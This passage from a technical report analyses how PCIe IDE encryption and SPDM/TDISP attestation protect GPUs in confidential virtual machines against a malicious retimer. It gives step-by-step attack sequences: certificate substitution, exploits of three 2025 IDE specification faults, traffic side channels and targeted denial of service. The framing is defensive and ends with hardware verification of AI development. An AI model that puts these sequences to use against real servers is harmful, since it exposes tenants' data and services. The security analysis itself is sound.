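Selective IDE applies only to certain packets, which the port selects by their address or by the number of the device involved. Manocha notes that it doesn't allow I/O reads and writes, an older type of request separate from memory access. A mistake in the selection rules could leave packets unencrypted without any check failing. An operator can reduce this risk by also turning on Link IDE, which covers the remaining packets in its class of traffic, according to Sridevi and colleagues. The switch could still read those packets, but a retimer couldn't.

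Confidential virtual machines usually use Selective IDE. Synopsys says that TDISP allows Link IDE for directly connected devices but uses Selective IDE in the general case. Intel's specification for TDX Connect, its technology for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines, uses Selective IDE to keep switches outside the trust boundary (Intel, 2025). This is useful in the many AI servers that have a switch between the processor and the GPUs.

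Link IDE has one advantage over Selective IDE, which is that it exposes an unexpected switch. According to Synopsys, if someone secretly inserts a switch between two ports that expect a direct connection, the ports fail to establish a secure stream. An extra retimer would not cause this failure, because the two ports would still be the ends of a single link.

The extra retimer also cannot read the data. It has no port where a stream could end, so it never receives a key under either form of IDE. If a write crosses one switch and four retimers, only the switch among those five chips can read the data under Link IDE, and none of them can under Selective IDE.

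## How SPDM and TDISP set up keys and admit a device

The host sends the GPU its IDE keys over the link they will protect, through the retimer, before IDE is on. If the host sent them unprotected, the retimer could copy them and decrypt all later traffic on the link.

The two ends therefore first use SPDM to set up a separate encrypted session, and the host sends the IDE keys inside it. TDISP uses the same session to prepare the GPU for a confidential virtual machine. TDX Connect is Intel's version of this process. Intel describes the TDX Connect architecture specification, document 354629, as the processor's side of TDISP 1.0.

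### A mailbox with untrusted carriers

A PCIe device receives SPDM messages through a mailbox called Data Object Exchange (DOE). The mailbox is a few registers in the device's configuration space, which the host uses to identify and set up the device. Software on the host writes a message into one register, 32 bits at a time, and reads the reply from another. The device has one second to reply, according to Intel's guide for device makers (2023). The mailbox has no protection of its own, so a retimer can read and change the packets that carry these messages.

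The *TEE security manager* (TSM) composes the messages on the host, and the *device security manager* (DSM) on the GPU responds to them. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, here the confidential virtual machine. In TDX Connect, the TSM is mainly the TDX module, Intel software that the processor isolates from the *hypervisor*, the program that runs the virtual machines.

The TDX module gives each message to the hypervisor, which copies it into the mailbox and brings back the reply. A confidential virtual machine isn't supposed to trust the hypervisor, so the exchange has to be safe even when a hostile party carries the messages. A retimer also carries these messages, and it can drop, delay or change them just as the hypervisor can.

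### From certificates to session keys

To connect to a device, the TDX module sends these requests in order, according to Intel:

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle which version of SPDM and which cryptographic methods the two ends will use.
2. GET_CERTIFICATE fetches the GPU's certificate chain. Each certificate contains a public key, and each key signs the next certificate. A typical chain runs from the manufacturer's root key, through an intermediate key, to a key that belongs to this one GPU.
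3. KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH create the session keys.
4. GET_MEASUREMENTS fetches the GPU's *measurements*, which are mainly digests of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them.
5. Two TDISP requests check which version and features of TDISP the GPU supports.

The third step uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange on an elliptic curve. Both ends know a public point G on the curve. The TSM picks a secret number a and sends aG, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends bG. Each end then multiplies the point it received by its own secret:

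a(bG) = b(aG) = abG

Both ends derive the session keys from abG. A retimer can read aG and bG, but nobody knows a practical way to compute abG from them on today's computers.

A retimer that can change messages could instead pick its own secret c and send cG to both ends. It would then share the secret acG with the TSM and bcG with the GPU, so it could decrypt each message from one end and re-encrypt it for the other.

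The GPU's signature prevents this. The GPU signs a hash of the messages so far, including both points, using the private key that matches its certificate. If the retimer has replaced the TSM's point, the GPU signs cG, but the TSM sent aG. If it has replaced the GPU's point, the TSM receives cG, but the signature covers bG. In both cases the signature fails verification and the TSM ends the exchange. The hash also covers the first step, so verification also fails if a retimer removes the stronger algorithms from the list.

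The host authenticates the device but not the reverse, because TDX Connect doesn't support SPDM's option for the device to authenticate the host. The device guide explains that a TSM may be software, which is hard to provision with a certificate and a private key. A retimer could therefore pose as the host and open its own session with the GPU. It wouldn't get any of the customer's data this way unless it could also convince the host's side that it is the GPU.

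### Delivery of the IDE keys

Once the session exists, the TDX module generates the six random keys that make up one of the stream's two key sets. It writes them into the root port's registers on the processor chip and sends them to the GPU in six KEY_PROG messages. The SPDM session encrypts these messages with AES-256-GCM, so only ciphertext passes through the retimer.

The TSM then sends K_SET_GO messages to activate the keys. The receivers at both ends have to be ready before the transmitters start, or a port could get a packet it can't yet decrypt.

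Finally, the host sets an enable bit at the GPU and then one at the root port. Link IDE requires this order. If the root port were enabled first, it would encrypt the packet that turns on IDE at the GPU, and the GPU would reject it. Intel's guide notes that the stream could then not be enabled.

The SPDM session stays open afterwards. If it ends, the IDE stream becomes insecure and the GPU stops handling confidential data.

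### The four states of a device interface

TDISP assigns devices in units called *TEE device interfaces*. An interface can be a whole GPU or one of the virtual functions it is split into. Different virtual machines can use different interfaces on one GPU, but these interfaces all share one SPDM session and one default IDE stream. A virtual machine that accepts a single interface must also trust the DSM that manages all of them.

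The DSM keeps each interface in one of four states:

| State | Who can change the configuration | Use by a virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor | Ordinary use only, with no access to private memory |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | Nobody, without causing an error | None yet, but the virtual machine can inspect the configuration |
| RUN | Nobody, without causing an error | Confidential use |
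| ERROR | Nobody, until the host stops the interface | None, and the GPU must not reveal confidential data |

The TSM moves an interface between these states with messages inside the SPDM session. LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST fixes the configuration. The GPU's reply contains a random number that START_INTERFACE_REQUEST must repeat, so the hypervisor can't unlock the interface, change it and lock it again unnoticed. GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT returns a description of the locked configuration. If the virtual machine accepts the device, START_INTERFACE_REQUEST moves the interface to RUN. STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST makes the GPU finish its outstanding traffic, erase the virtual machine's data and return to CONFIG_UNLOCKED.

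In the RUN state, the GPU marks its requests to the host's memory with the *T bit*, a flag that IDE authenticates along with the rest of the packet. The IOMMU uses tables that the TDX module controls for packets with the T bit, and tables that the hypervisor controls for ordinary packets. Only the TDX module's tables can lead to a virtual machine's private memory.

These rules limit what a retimer can do by sending a packet without IDE protection. The packet has no valid T bit, so it can reach only the host memory that the hypervisor's tables allow, which never includes private memory. In the other direction, the GPU rejects ordinary packets addressed to its protected registers.

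An interface enters ERROR if its IDE stream fails, the SPDM session ends, or someone resets it or changes its locked configuration. Recovery depends on the type of IDE, which may explain why sources disagree about whether an IDE failure requires a reset. With Selective IDE, the host can stop the interfaces, turn the stream off and on again, and restart the interfaces, as long as configuration packets travel outside the stream. Link IDE on the main traffic class also covers the configuration packets, so after a failure the host can't reach the GPU without resetting it.

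The GPU stops working instead of reporting an error, because a man in the middle could block or delay the report. The virtual machine will usually detect this because every bit it reads from the GPU's registers is a one. It can then have the TSM request the interface's state from the GPU.

### What the virtual machine has to check

The virtual machine decides whether to admit the device, and the TDX module enforces that decision. The virtual machine has to judge the certificate chain, the measurements and the interface report, all of which it gets through the hypervisor. To detect tampering, it computes SHA-384 digests of what it received, and the TDX module compares them with the digests it stored when the originals arrived. A match shows that the documents came from the other end of the SPDM session, but not that a genuine GPU is at that end.

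The virtual machine therefore has to compare the chain's root certificate with one it already has from a trusted manufacturer. It should also check that the chain belongs to the expected kind of device and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the keys. Then it compares the measurements with the values the manufacturer publishes for its current firmware, and rejects a GPU in debug mode. It can do all this itself or send the evidence to a server the customer runs.

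The interface report describes how the hypervisor has set up the GPU. The device guide lists which parts the TDX module checks:

| Part of the report | What the TDX module requires | What remains for the virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the GPU blocks firmware updates while locked or running | Nothing | Decide whether to allow them |
| Address Translation Services | Off | Nothing |
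| Page requests, with which a device asks for missing memory pages | Off | Nothing |
| Address ranges of the GPU's registers, and which of them the GPU protects | Nothing | Compare them with what the hypervisor has mapped |
| Device-specific information | Nothing | Interpret it, if the manufacturer explains it |

Intel's 2025 specification is a little less strict about Address Translation Services, which can let a device bypass the IOMMU. Under this specification, the module may allow the feature for devices built into the processor, but external devices would need an additional access control.

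Measurements can also be out of date. The hypervisor collects them when it connects the GPU and may keep them for virtual machines that start much later. If the GPU allows firmware updates in the meantime, the old measurements may no longer describe it. The virtual machine can therefore choose a random number and send it with a request for new measurements. The GPU signs the number together with the results, so the virtual machine can detect a recording of an earlier answer, which would contain a different number.

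After these checks, the virtual machine approves the mappings of the GPU's registers and of its own memory, and requests that the interface start.

### Differences on AMD and Arm

SEV-TIO is AMD's counterpart to TDX Connect. Its TSM is firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, a dedicated processor on the same chip. As with Intel, the hypervisor carries the SPDM messages.

Intel's module verifies the signatures in a device's certificate chain. AMD's firmware doesn't validate the chain and uses the device's key "as if it is trustworthy", according to the *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025). Intel's check can't detect a chain that an attacker has generated from their own root, because every signature in it can be correct. So on both platforms, the virtual machine has to recognise the root.

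In AMD's white paper (2023), the virtual machine inspects the device in the locked state, as in TDX Connect. AMD's 2025 specification also lets the hypervisor move the interface to RUN before this inspection, so RUN on an AMD server doesn't prove that a virtual machine has accepted the device. Until the virtual machine approves the device, the IOMMU blocks the device from private memory, and the virtual machine can't use the device's protected registers.

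AMD's firmware gives the virtual machine a flag that shows whether the device's measurements are recent. The flag is set if the hypervisor collected them after binding the interface to the virtual machine. It is only useful while the device's firmware stays the same, so the virtual machine should also check that the interface blocks firmware updates.

On Arm, the TSM is the Realm Management Monitor, a small layer of trusted software that also manages confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. All three companies use the same messages on the link because these come from the shared standards, but the host-side commands vary and are still changing. Intel, for example, has a September 2026 draft of a new interface for a simplified TDX Connect.

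### A retimer that interferes with the set-up

Suppose a purpose-built retimer tries to disrupt or take over this process. The outcomes in the table follow from the rules above.

| What the retimer does | What happens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records the whole exchange | It sees aG, bG and encrypted messages | It learns no keys |
| Drops or delays messages | The TSM gets no valid reply | Denial of service |
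| Replaces a point in the key exchange, or removes algorithms from the list | The GPU's signature doesn't match | Denial of service |
| Replays messages from an earlier session | The new session has different keys | Denial of service at most |
| Presents the GPU's real certificate as its own | It has no private key to sign with | Denial of service |
| Presents a certificate that it made itself | The TSM may open a session with it | Depends on the virtual machine's policy |
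| Changes the GPU's configuration before the lock | The change may appear in the interface report | Depends on the virtual machine's policy |
| Changes the GPU's configuration after the lock | The GPU ignores the change or enters ERROR | Denial of service at most |
| Blocks the packet that turns on IDE at the GPU | The GPU rejects the root port's encrypted packets | Denial of service |
| Hides the GPU's support for TDISP | The host offers the GPU as an ordinary device | Depends on the virtual machine's policy |

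The retimer can change the GPU's configuration because, according to the 2023 guide, Intel's host sends configuration packets outside the IDE stream. Denial of service is easy throughout; for example, losing any one of the six KEY_PROG messages stops the set-up. The guide says that devices don't have to protect virtual machines against denial of service.

A retimer can also drop the stop message when the virtual machine has finished. The GPU then keeps the customer's data longer than it should, but it must still erase the data before the interface returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, so the next customer can't read it.

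#### A substituted certificate

The most dangerous attempt is for the retimer to present a certificate it made itself. It would open one session with the TSM under that certificate and another with the real GPU, which doesn't authenticate the host. The TSM would send the retimer one set of IDE keys, and the retimer would choose a different set for the GPU. It could then decrypt every packet, read or change it, and re-encrypt it with the other set. It could also invent measurements and an interface report to match a genuine GPU's.

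Every digest and signature would be consistent, because the retimer is the other end of the TSM's session. The attack fails only when the virtual machine finds that the certificate chain doesn't lead to a root it trusts. If the customer's software skips this check, or accepts any chain whose signatures are correct, IDE gives no protection against this retimer.

A private key stolen from another GPU made by the same manufacturer would pass the comparison. The virtual machine could reject it only if the manufacturer had revoked the key or the customer knew which individual GPU to expect.

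Malicious firmware on an ordinary retimer probably couldn't carry out this attack, even against a careless customer, because the retimer would need circuits that decrypt and encrypt packets at full link speed.

#### Fallback to an unencrypted link

Once an interface is in RUN, a retimer can't move its confidential traffic to an unencrypted link. If IDE fails, the GPU enters ERROR. But before the set-up begins, the host reads the GPU's configuration space over the unprotected link to find out whether the GPU supports IDE and TDISP. A retimer or a hostile hypervisor could change the answers so that the GPU seems to support neither.

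The host could then still assign the GPU to the virtual machine as an ordinary device. TDX Connect first assigns devices this way even in normal operation, so that the virtual machine can discover TDISP and request the confidential mode. AMD also allows ordinary assignment for virtual machines that can't or don't use TDISP.

In this mode the GPU can't access the virtual machine's private memory, but it can access memory that the virtual machine shares with it. If the driver copies a prompt or a model's weights into that shared memory without encrypting them first, the data crosses the link in readable form, and no check fails because none has been started.

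A customer can prevent this by withholding all secrets until the TSM confirms that the virtual machine has accepted the interface, or by encrypting the data in software. Under the first policy, hiding the GPU's features only denies service. Software that treats the confidential mode as optional, perhaps to support older servers, remains vulnerable.

### What attestation reports about retimers

None of the three documents the virtual machine inspects has an entry for retimers. The certificate chain identifies the GPU, the measurements describe the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the interface report covers the interface the virtual machine will use. The processor's attestation covers the processor and its TSM.

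A manufacturer could use the device-specific part of the report to list retimers that the GPU's port detected during link training. But a hostile retimer could omit the mark that reveals it, so an empty list would be weak evidence that there are none. A customer therefore can't learn from attestation how many retimers are in the path, who made them or which firmware they run.

The omission fits the design, which treats everything between the two ports as potentially hostile. AMD's white paper says IDE should prevent switches, physical attackers and malicious devices along the path from acting as a man in the middle. Retimers also sit on that path, though the paper doesn't name them.

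## What a retimer can still do when IDE is on

When IDE is on and only authorised parties hold the keys, a retimer can't read the data in a packet or change it unnoticed. It can still delay a genuine packet, and the receiving port must then detect that the packet is out of place. In December 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three faults in the IDE specification that could lead a port to accept such packets.

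### Three faults in the specification

Four Intel employees found the faults, and CERT/CC published them on 9 December 2025. Each has a CVE number. They all make the receiver accept a legitimate sender's packet at the wrong time, but none of them breaks the encryption or lets an attacker forge an authentication code.

#### CVE-2025-9612: forbidden reordering

IDE's counters are supposed to expose any packet order that PCIe's rules forbid, but they don't always do so. According to The Hacker News (2025), a receiving port may lack an integrity check, so it can process stale data after someone has reordered the traffic.

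The public descriptions don't give the exact sequence of packets, but a simple example shows the likely harm. Suppose the processor queries the GPU to check whether a job is finished. The GPU writes the result to the server's memory and then replies that the job is finished. If the reply arrives before the result, the software reads whatever the memory held before. IDE's count of writes should catch this case, so the fault presumably involves a less obvious one.

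A purpose-built retimer is well placed to exploit the fault. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) describes the attacker as a man in the middle who observes and reorders protected packets. The retimer could choose packets by their visible headers without a key. An ordinary retimer running malicious firmware would lack the circuits to hold one packet while another passes.

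#### CVE-2025-9613: a reply that arrives after the timeout

Every read has a *tag*, a number in the header that the reply repeats so that the sender can match the two. If no reply arrives in time, the sender reports a *completion timeout* and may reuse the tag. The specification didn't give enough guidance on what happens if the old reply then arrives. According to CERT/CC, the reply can end up in the wrong security context.

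Suppose two virtual machines, A and B, use different interfaces on the same GPU and share its IDE stream. A retimer could then proceed as follows:

1. The root port sends the GPU a read for A with tag 5, and the retimer holds it.
2. The root port times out and uses tag 5 for a read for B.
3. The retimer releases A's read, and the GPU answers it with A's data.
4. The root port matches the answer to B's read, and B receives A's data.

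Every packet has a valid authentication code, and the packets stay in order as long as the retimer also holds back all later reads on the stream. Holding them takes little storage, because a protected read occupies about 40 bytes on a PCIe 5.0 link and a thousand of them about 40 kB.

The attack is noisy, though, because each attempt causes a timeout, and the GPU's response to B's read later arrives with no outstanding request to match. Many hosts may reset the GPU after the timeout, which would end the attack.

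#### CVE-2025-9614: a write from the previous customer

When a virtual machine gives up a GPU, the host stops the GPU's interface and can then bind it to another customer's virtual machine. The stop message makes the GPU finish its outstanding traffic, but a packet that has left the GPU may not have reached the root port. A retimer can hold the GPU's last write and forge the link-level acknowledgement, so the GPU treats the write as delivered.

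If the stream keeps its keys for the next customer, the old write still has a valid code and is still next in the sequence. The retimer can release it after the handover, and the root port will accept it. If the new virtual machine has opened that address to the GPU, the write puts the previous customer's data into the new customer's memory.

At least on Intel's platform, the GPU's reply to the stop message doesn't reveal the missing write, because the reply travels in configuration packets outside the IDE stream. A protected read would reveal it, because its reply includes a count of earlier writes. Changing the keys at every handover would also work, since the root port would reject a write that the GPU had encrypted with an old key. However, the interfaces on one GPU normally share a stream, so a host has a reason to keep the keys when only one of several customers leaves.

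Of the three faults, this one probably suits a retimer best. The retimer has to hold only one packet, and this causes no timeout. It can also guess when a handover is coming, because it can detect when the host uses the GPU's SPDM mailbox, even though it can't read the messages. The attack is easiest when one customer has the whole GPU, because otherwise the retimer would have to hold other customers' writes too.

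### Low scores, and a slow correction

Published severity scores for the three faults differ considerably on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Intel (2025) rates all three as low, and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) gives the same scores under CVSS version 4.0. Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) lists higher scores in *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) and *CVE-2025-9614* (2025), and its database shows 5.1 for MITRE's CVE-2025-9612.

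| Fault | Intel, CVSS 4.0 | Intel, CVSS 3.1 | INCIBE, CVSS 3.x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-9612 (reordering) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| CVE-2025-9613 (completion timeout) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-9614 (rekeying) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Intel's scores assume a complex attack by software that already has high privileges on the host. A malicious retimer needs no such privileges, but someone has to install it. Assuming a physical attacker instead hardly changes the score, which becomes 3.1 under CVSS version 3.1. The impact rating matters more. Intel rates the effect on confidentiality and integrity as low, and rating both as high raises the physical attacker's score to 5.7. The higher rating seems fairer for a customer who rents a confidential virtual machine to keep data away from others. PCI-SIG warned of an adversary that "can breach isolation between trusted execution environments",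 according to The Hacker News.

CERT/CC's record covers 25 organisations:

| Status | Organisations |
| --- | --- |
| Affected | AMD, Intel |
| Not affected | Dell, F5 Networks, Keysight, NVIDIA |
| Unknown | 19 others, including Arm, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Synopsys |

The record doesn't include a reason for NVIDIA's status, so it's unclear whether its IDE ports perform the missing checks or avoid the problem in another way. Synopsys's unknown status matters more than most because it sells IDE designs to other chipmakers. The list doesn't include Astera Labs, Broadcom, Marvell or Microchip, which is unsurprising for retimers because they forward IDE packets without taking part in IDE.

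The affected Intel products are Xeon 6 processors with P-cores and the related 6700P-B and 6500P-B chips. For the rekeying fault, Intel recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as an additional defence, which it expected to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Therefore, few customers can have depended on Intel's implementation when the faults became public. For the other two faults, Intel refers users to its guidance, but its *Advisory Guidance* lists no technical document for any of the three. AMD said that its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected and that it was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG.

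PCI-SIG's correction is a draft engineering change notice called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". It amends version 7.0 of the specification and is due to become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1. MITRE lists versions before 7.1 as affected by the reordering fault, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-9613* lists versions before 6.5 as affected by the timeout fault.

There has been little visible progress in 2026. CERT/CC, Intel and AMD haven't revised their notices since the day they published them, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the draft is final. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* reported at the time that hardware vendors were still investigating the impact.

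Changing the IDE keys at every handover should be one of the easier repairs, because the TDX module already creates the keys and new software could change them. A customer could then insist on a sufficiently new module, because the processor's attestation covers the module. Adding a missing check to a port is harder, because the port has to perform it in hardware at full link speed. CERT/CC expects both firmware and hardware updates.

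### Headers, sizes and timing

The three faults are mistakes that PCI-SIG can correct, but IDE leaves other information visible to a retimer by design. For every protected packet, a purpose-built retimer can see the type, the length, the sender's number, the stream number and at least part of any memory address. It can also record when the packet passed, to within nanoseconds. Encryption doesn't hide the size, because AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext and IDE adds no padding.

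These details can reveal a lot about an AI server's work. If a server splits a model with 70 billion parameters across eight GPUs, a retimer on one link would count about 17.5 GB of data as the model loads, which is enough to estimate the model's size. If the GPU sends each new token to the processor as soon as it is ready, a regular series of small packets would reveal the length of the answer.

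The management bus is slow enough to make stealing a large model hard, but it is fast enough for this data. Sending one four-byte count every millisecond uses 4 kB a second, about 3% of what a typical I2C bus can carry. Malicious firmware on an ordinary retimer could collect less, because the chip has no circuits for reading packets, but it could probably still record when the link enters a low-power state.

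PCIe 6.0's partial header encryption reduces this leakage. Chhabriya says its purpose is to prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from such indirect information. The four settings differ in how finely an observer can still locate an access in memory:

| Highest address bit hidden | Smallest block an observer can tell apart |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 bytes |
| 17 | 256 KiB |
| 25 | 64 MiB |
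| 33 | 16 GiB |
| 41 | 4 TiB |

At the 256 KiB setting, an observer could still tell one large buffer from another. At 4 TiB, nearly all of a server's memory might look like the same place. But a switch needs the visible bits to route packets. If eight GPUs each had a 256 GiB address range, all eight ranges could fit in one 4 TiB block, and a switch couldn't tell them apart. The operator would have to space the ranges further apart or accept a weaker setting.

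The feature is optional and covers only requests that access memory. Reply headers stay entirely unencrypted. The length, type and timing of every packet also stay visible under all four settings.

### No measurements on IDE traffic yet

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much an observer can learn from IDE-encrypted PCIe traffic. The evidence comes from related cases, none of which exactly matches a retimer's position.

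*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) comes closest to showing what a retimer could learn with IDE on. It infers a neural network's structure without reading any data. The attacker learns when each GPU program starts and ends and the size of each copy from the PCIe link, and the type, address and time of every memory access from the GPU's memory bus. The memory accesses reveal how much each program reads and writes and how soon it reuses the data. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, points out that such an attack works even if the data is encrypted. A retimer would see only the PCIe traffic, so the result shows that the method is possible but not how well it would work from a retimer.

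Other attackers have learned useful things without any view of the packets, by measuring how a victim's traffic delays their own:

- *USBSnoop* (2025) summarises an earlier attack called Invisible Probe, in which a network card shared a PCIe switch with a GPU. The delays revealed the architecture of machine-learning models and, through screen updates, a user's typing pattern.
- Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman (2023), in *IOTLB-SC*, used a programmable card to time the IOMMU's cache of recent address translations. They obtained traces of a database running on a GPU, and the two devices only had to share a root port.
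- *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program on one GPU that repeatedly reads the server's memory while another GPU runs a language model. The reads slow down while the model is generating text. From the length of the slowdown, the attacker infers how long the answer is and whether the model refused the request.
- Zhang and Marquez (2025), in *NVBleed*, and their colleagues measured delays and performance counters on NVLink. They could tell 18 applications apart. On Google's cloud, they also identified 3D characters that another virtual machine was rendering, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) above 88%.

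A retimer on the victim's own link would receive each packet directly, so an attacker could probably use it to infer the same kinds of facts at least as well, if the relevant traffic crosses that link.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses the timing and size of encrypted internet packets between users and language models to identify the model and the category of the prompt. The attack may not be as accurate on PCIe traffic, because that traffic follows the GPU's memory copies, which are less closely tied to the text than packets sent as the model produces it.

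Measurements on NVIDIA's confidential computing don't settle the question either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* intercepted 4,394 transfers between the processor and a management processor on the GPU, and looked for a relation between a transfer's size and duration. It lists the timing as a possible leak of the size. But NVIDIA's driver had encrypted those transfers in software. The newer Blackwell GPUs still pass their PCIe copies through bounce buffers, areas of shared memory that hold software-encrypted data, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). With IDE, a retimer could read a packet's size from its header and wouldn't need to infer it from timing.

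These results suggest that a retimer could learn a model's approximate size, how busy it is and perhaps the length of its answers. They give no reason to think it could recover the model's weights. When Zhu and colleagues copied entire models from an unencrypted link, they took the weights from the packets' contents, which IDE hides.

### Messages below the encryption

Everything that the data link and physical layers add or exchange is outside IDE's protection, and a purpose-built retimer can forge any of it.

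| Unprotected message | What the retimer can do | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and equalization messages | Remove speeds or choose bad settings | A slow link, or none |
| Negative acknowledgements | Request packets again without need | Less bandwidth |
| Acknowledgements | Confirm a packet that it is holding back | The sender doesn't notice the delay |
| Buffer-space updates (flow control) | Withhold them | The link stalls |
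| Buffer-space updates (flow control) | Promise more space than there is | The receiver may lose packets, and the stream fails |

None of these messages contains a key or customer data, so forging them mainly harms availability. Forged acknowledgements are the exception, because an attacker on the link needs them to exploit the three specification faults. Without a forged acknowledgement, the sender would soon retransmit the packet that the attacker is holding back.

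A retimer also has to forge acknowledgements carefully. Intel's *Arria 10 Avalon Streaming with SR-IOV IP for PCIe User Guide* (2024) lists an acknowledgement for a packet that isn't outstanding as a fatal error, so a single miscount would probably bring down the link.

PCI-SIG could have hidden more of this by encrypting the link at a lower level. But a retimer has to read and change some ordered sets to work, so it would have needed a key for them, and the customer would have had to trust the retimer.

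### One packet can stop a stream

A purpose-built retimer can stop a protected stream by flipping one bit of encrypted data and adjusting the link CRC to match. The authentication check then fails, and the TDISP interfaces that depend on the stream enter the ERROR state. If several virtual machines share the GPU, one corrupted packet can stop the confidential work of all of them.

Recovery takes much longer than the attack. After the host restarts the stream, each virtual machine has to check and accept its interface again and reload its model. Copying 17.5 GB over a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link with IDE takes at least 0.32 seconds. The customer also loses any unsaved work. The retimer can then repeat the attack. If it altered one packet a minute on a busy link, it would change about one in 13 billion, but a job that saved its progress every hour would never finish.

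Malicious firmware on an ordinary retimer can't aim so precisely, but on PCIe 5.0 it might cause the same failure by brute force. A badly scrambled packet passes the 32-bit link CRC by chance about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If the firmware could use the chip's error injector to scramble one packet in 1,000 at full link speed, one would pass the check roughly every six hours. PCIe 6.0 has a 64-bit CRC, so the same method would take more than a million years. On either version, the firmware could shut down the link instead, so the only advantage of brute force is that the failures look more like a hardware bug.

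With IDE, the altered packet causes an outage instead of silently giving the software wrong data. That's a good trade for most customers, but less good for one whose main concern is keeping the service running.

### Signs an operator could look for

The ports at the two ends of the link record errors. Intel's guide covers data link layer errors, and Sridevi and colleagues name three that IDE adds: "Misrouted IDE", "IDE Check Failed" and "PCRC Error" (for the optional plaintext CRC).

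| What the operator sees | Innocent explanation | What a retimer might be doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many "Bad TLP" errors, which report a wrong link CRC or sequence number | A worn connector or a marginal signal | Injecting errors |
| A link that is slower than it should be | Poor signal quality | Removing speeds during training |
| "IDE Check Failed" | A design bug or a defective chip | Changing, dropping or reordering packets |
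| Completion timeouts | An overloaded or faulty device | Holding reads or replies |
| Nothing | Normal operation | Copying headers and encrypted data |

Combinations of errors are more informative than single ones. On PCIe 5.0, noise would typically cause billions of "Bad TLP" errors before one damaged packet got past the link CRC. If a stream fails on a link with few such errors, noise is almost certainly not the cause, but the error record doesn't show whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a defective chip. Moving the suspect riser or cable to another server could help locate the cause, since a fault in the retimer should move with it.

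For the timeout fault, SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-9613* recommends that operators determine the normal rate of completion timeouts for each device type and investigate deviations. It also advises them to restrict physical and administrative access to IDE-protected links until updates arrive.

The root port's records are more reliable than the GPU's, because the GPU's error messages have to cross the retimer, which can hold them back. From inside a confidential virtual machine, the customer usually sees only that the GPU's registers read as all ones, and has to rely on the operator for the rest.

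### What still depends on the retimer

The table assumes that the virtual machine has authenticated the GPU and sends confidential data only through the protected stream.

| Property | Does it depend on the retimer when IDE is on? |
| --- | --- |
| Secrecy of the data in packets | No |
| Rejection of changed or invented packets | No |
| Correct order, and no stale packets | No if both ports have the corrections, otherwise possibly |
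| Secrecy of memory addresses | Yes, apart from the bits that partial header encryption hides |
| Secrecy of packet sizes, numbers and timing | Yes |
| Delivery of packets, and their delay | Yes |
| Speed of the link | Yes |

A specification update should change only the third row. In the meantime, the TSM, the software that controls the keys, could reduce the risk from the two faults that depend on delayed packets. It could replace a stream's keys after every completion timeout and every change of customer, and invalidate the old keys before the port reuses a tag or an interface. Any packet that the retimer had held since before the keys changed would then fail authentication. That would interrupt the stream, but it would keep one customer's data out of another's memory.

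## When the attacker owns the machine

Changing the keys at every handover protects a tenant from other tenants and from the server's operator. A regulator or chip maker may instead need protection from the hardware's owner. Either might want proof that a company ran an agreed safety test, or that exported chips are still in the country the buyer named. As the owner, the company chooses the servers' software and can open them whenever it likes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that the users themselves could be the attackers here, and that evading the rules could bring them large economic or military advantages.

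The threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing includes an adversary with physical access to the host, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. But it assumes the victim owns the confidential virtual machine, which has full control over the GPU's configuration. An adversary who owns the server also supplies the virtual machine. The retimer's importance then depends on which parts of the server the outside party can still trust.

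### Both ends attested

Suppose a regulator wants a lab to run a published safety test on a private model. The lab loads the test into a confidential virtual machine. The processor signs a measurement of the software, the GPU signs a report on its own state, and the regulator checks both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar scheme from the company EQTY Lab, in which a session key also signs any data or code that the machine loads later.

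IDE is useful here mostly for integrity. On an unencrypted link, the lab could install a purpose-built retimer that changes the model's answers on their way back to the processor, so that a dangerous model passes the test. With IDE, the changed packets fail authentication and the test stops. Secrecy matters less because the lab already has the model, unless the regulator wants to keep the test questions from the lab. Even with IDE, the retimer could still record the size and timing of each question.

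The regulator has to check which software is in the virtual machine, as well as whether the machine is genuine. TDISP can't do this, because it lets a virtual machine check a device. Even a perfect check covers only the work done inside the protected environment. Petrie and Aarne note that such software can verify how a chip was used but can't stop the owner from using it in other ways, for example by restarting the chip without the protection and training something else.

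### Only the accelerator trusted

Link encryption hides nothing from an owner that legitimately controls the host. The owner's software receives the decrypted data, so a retimer that recorded the packets would only give the owner an encrypted copy of data it already has. The owner could also build its own host, since a GPU under TDX Connect doesn't authenticate the host.

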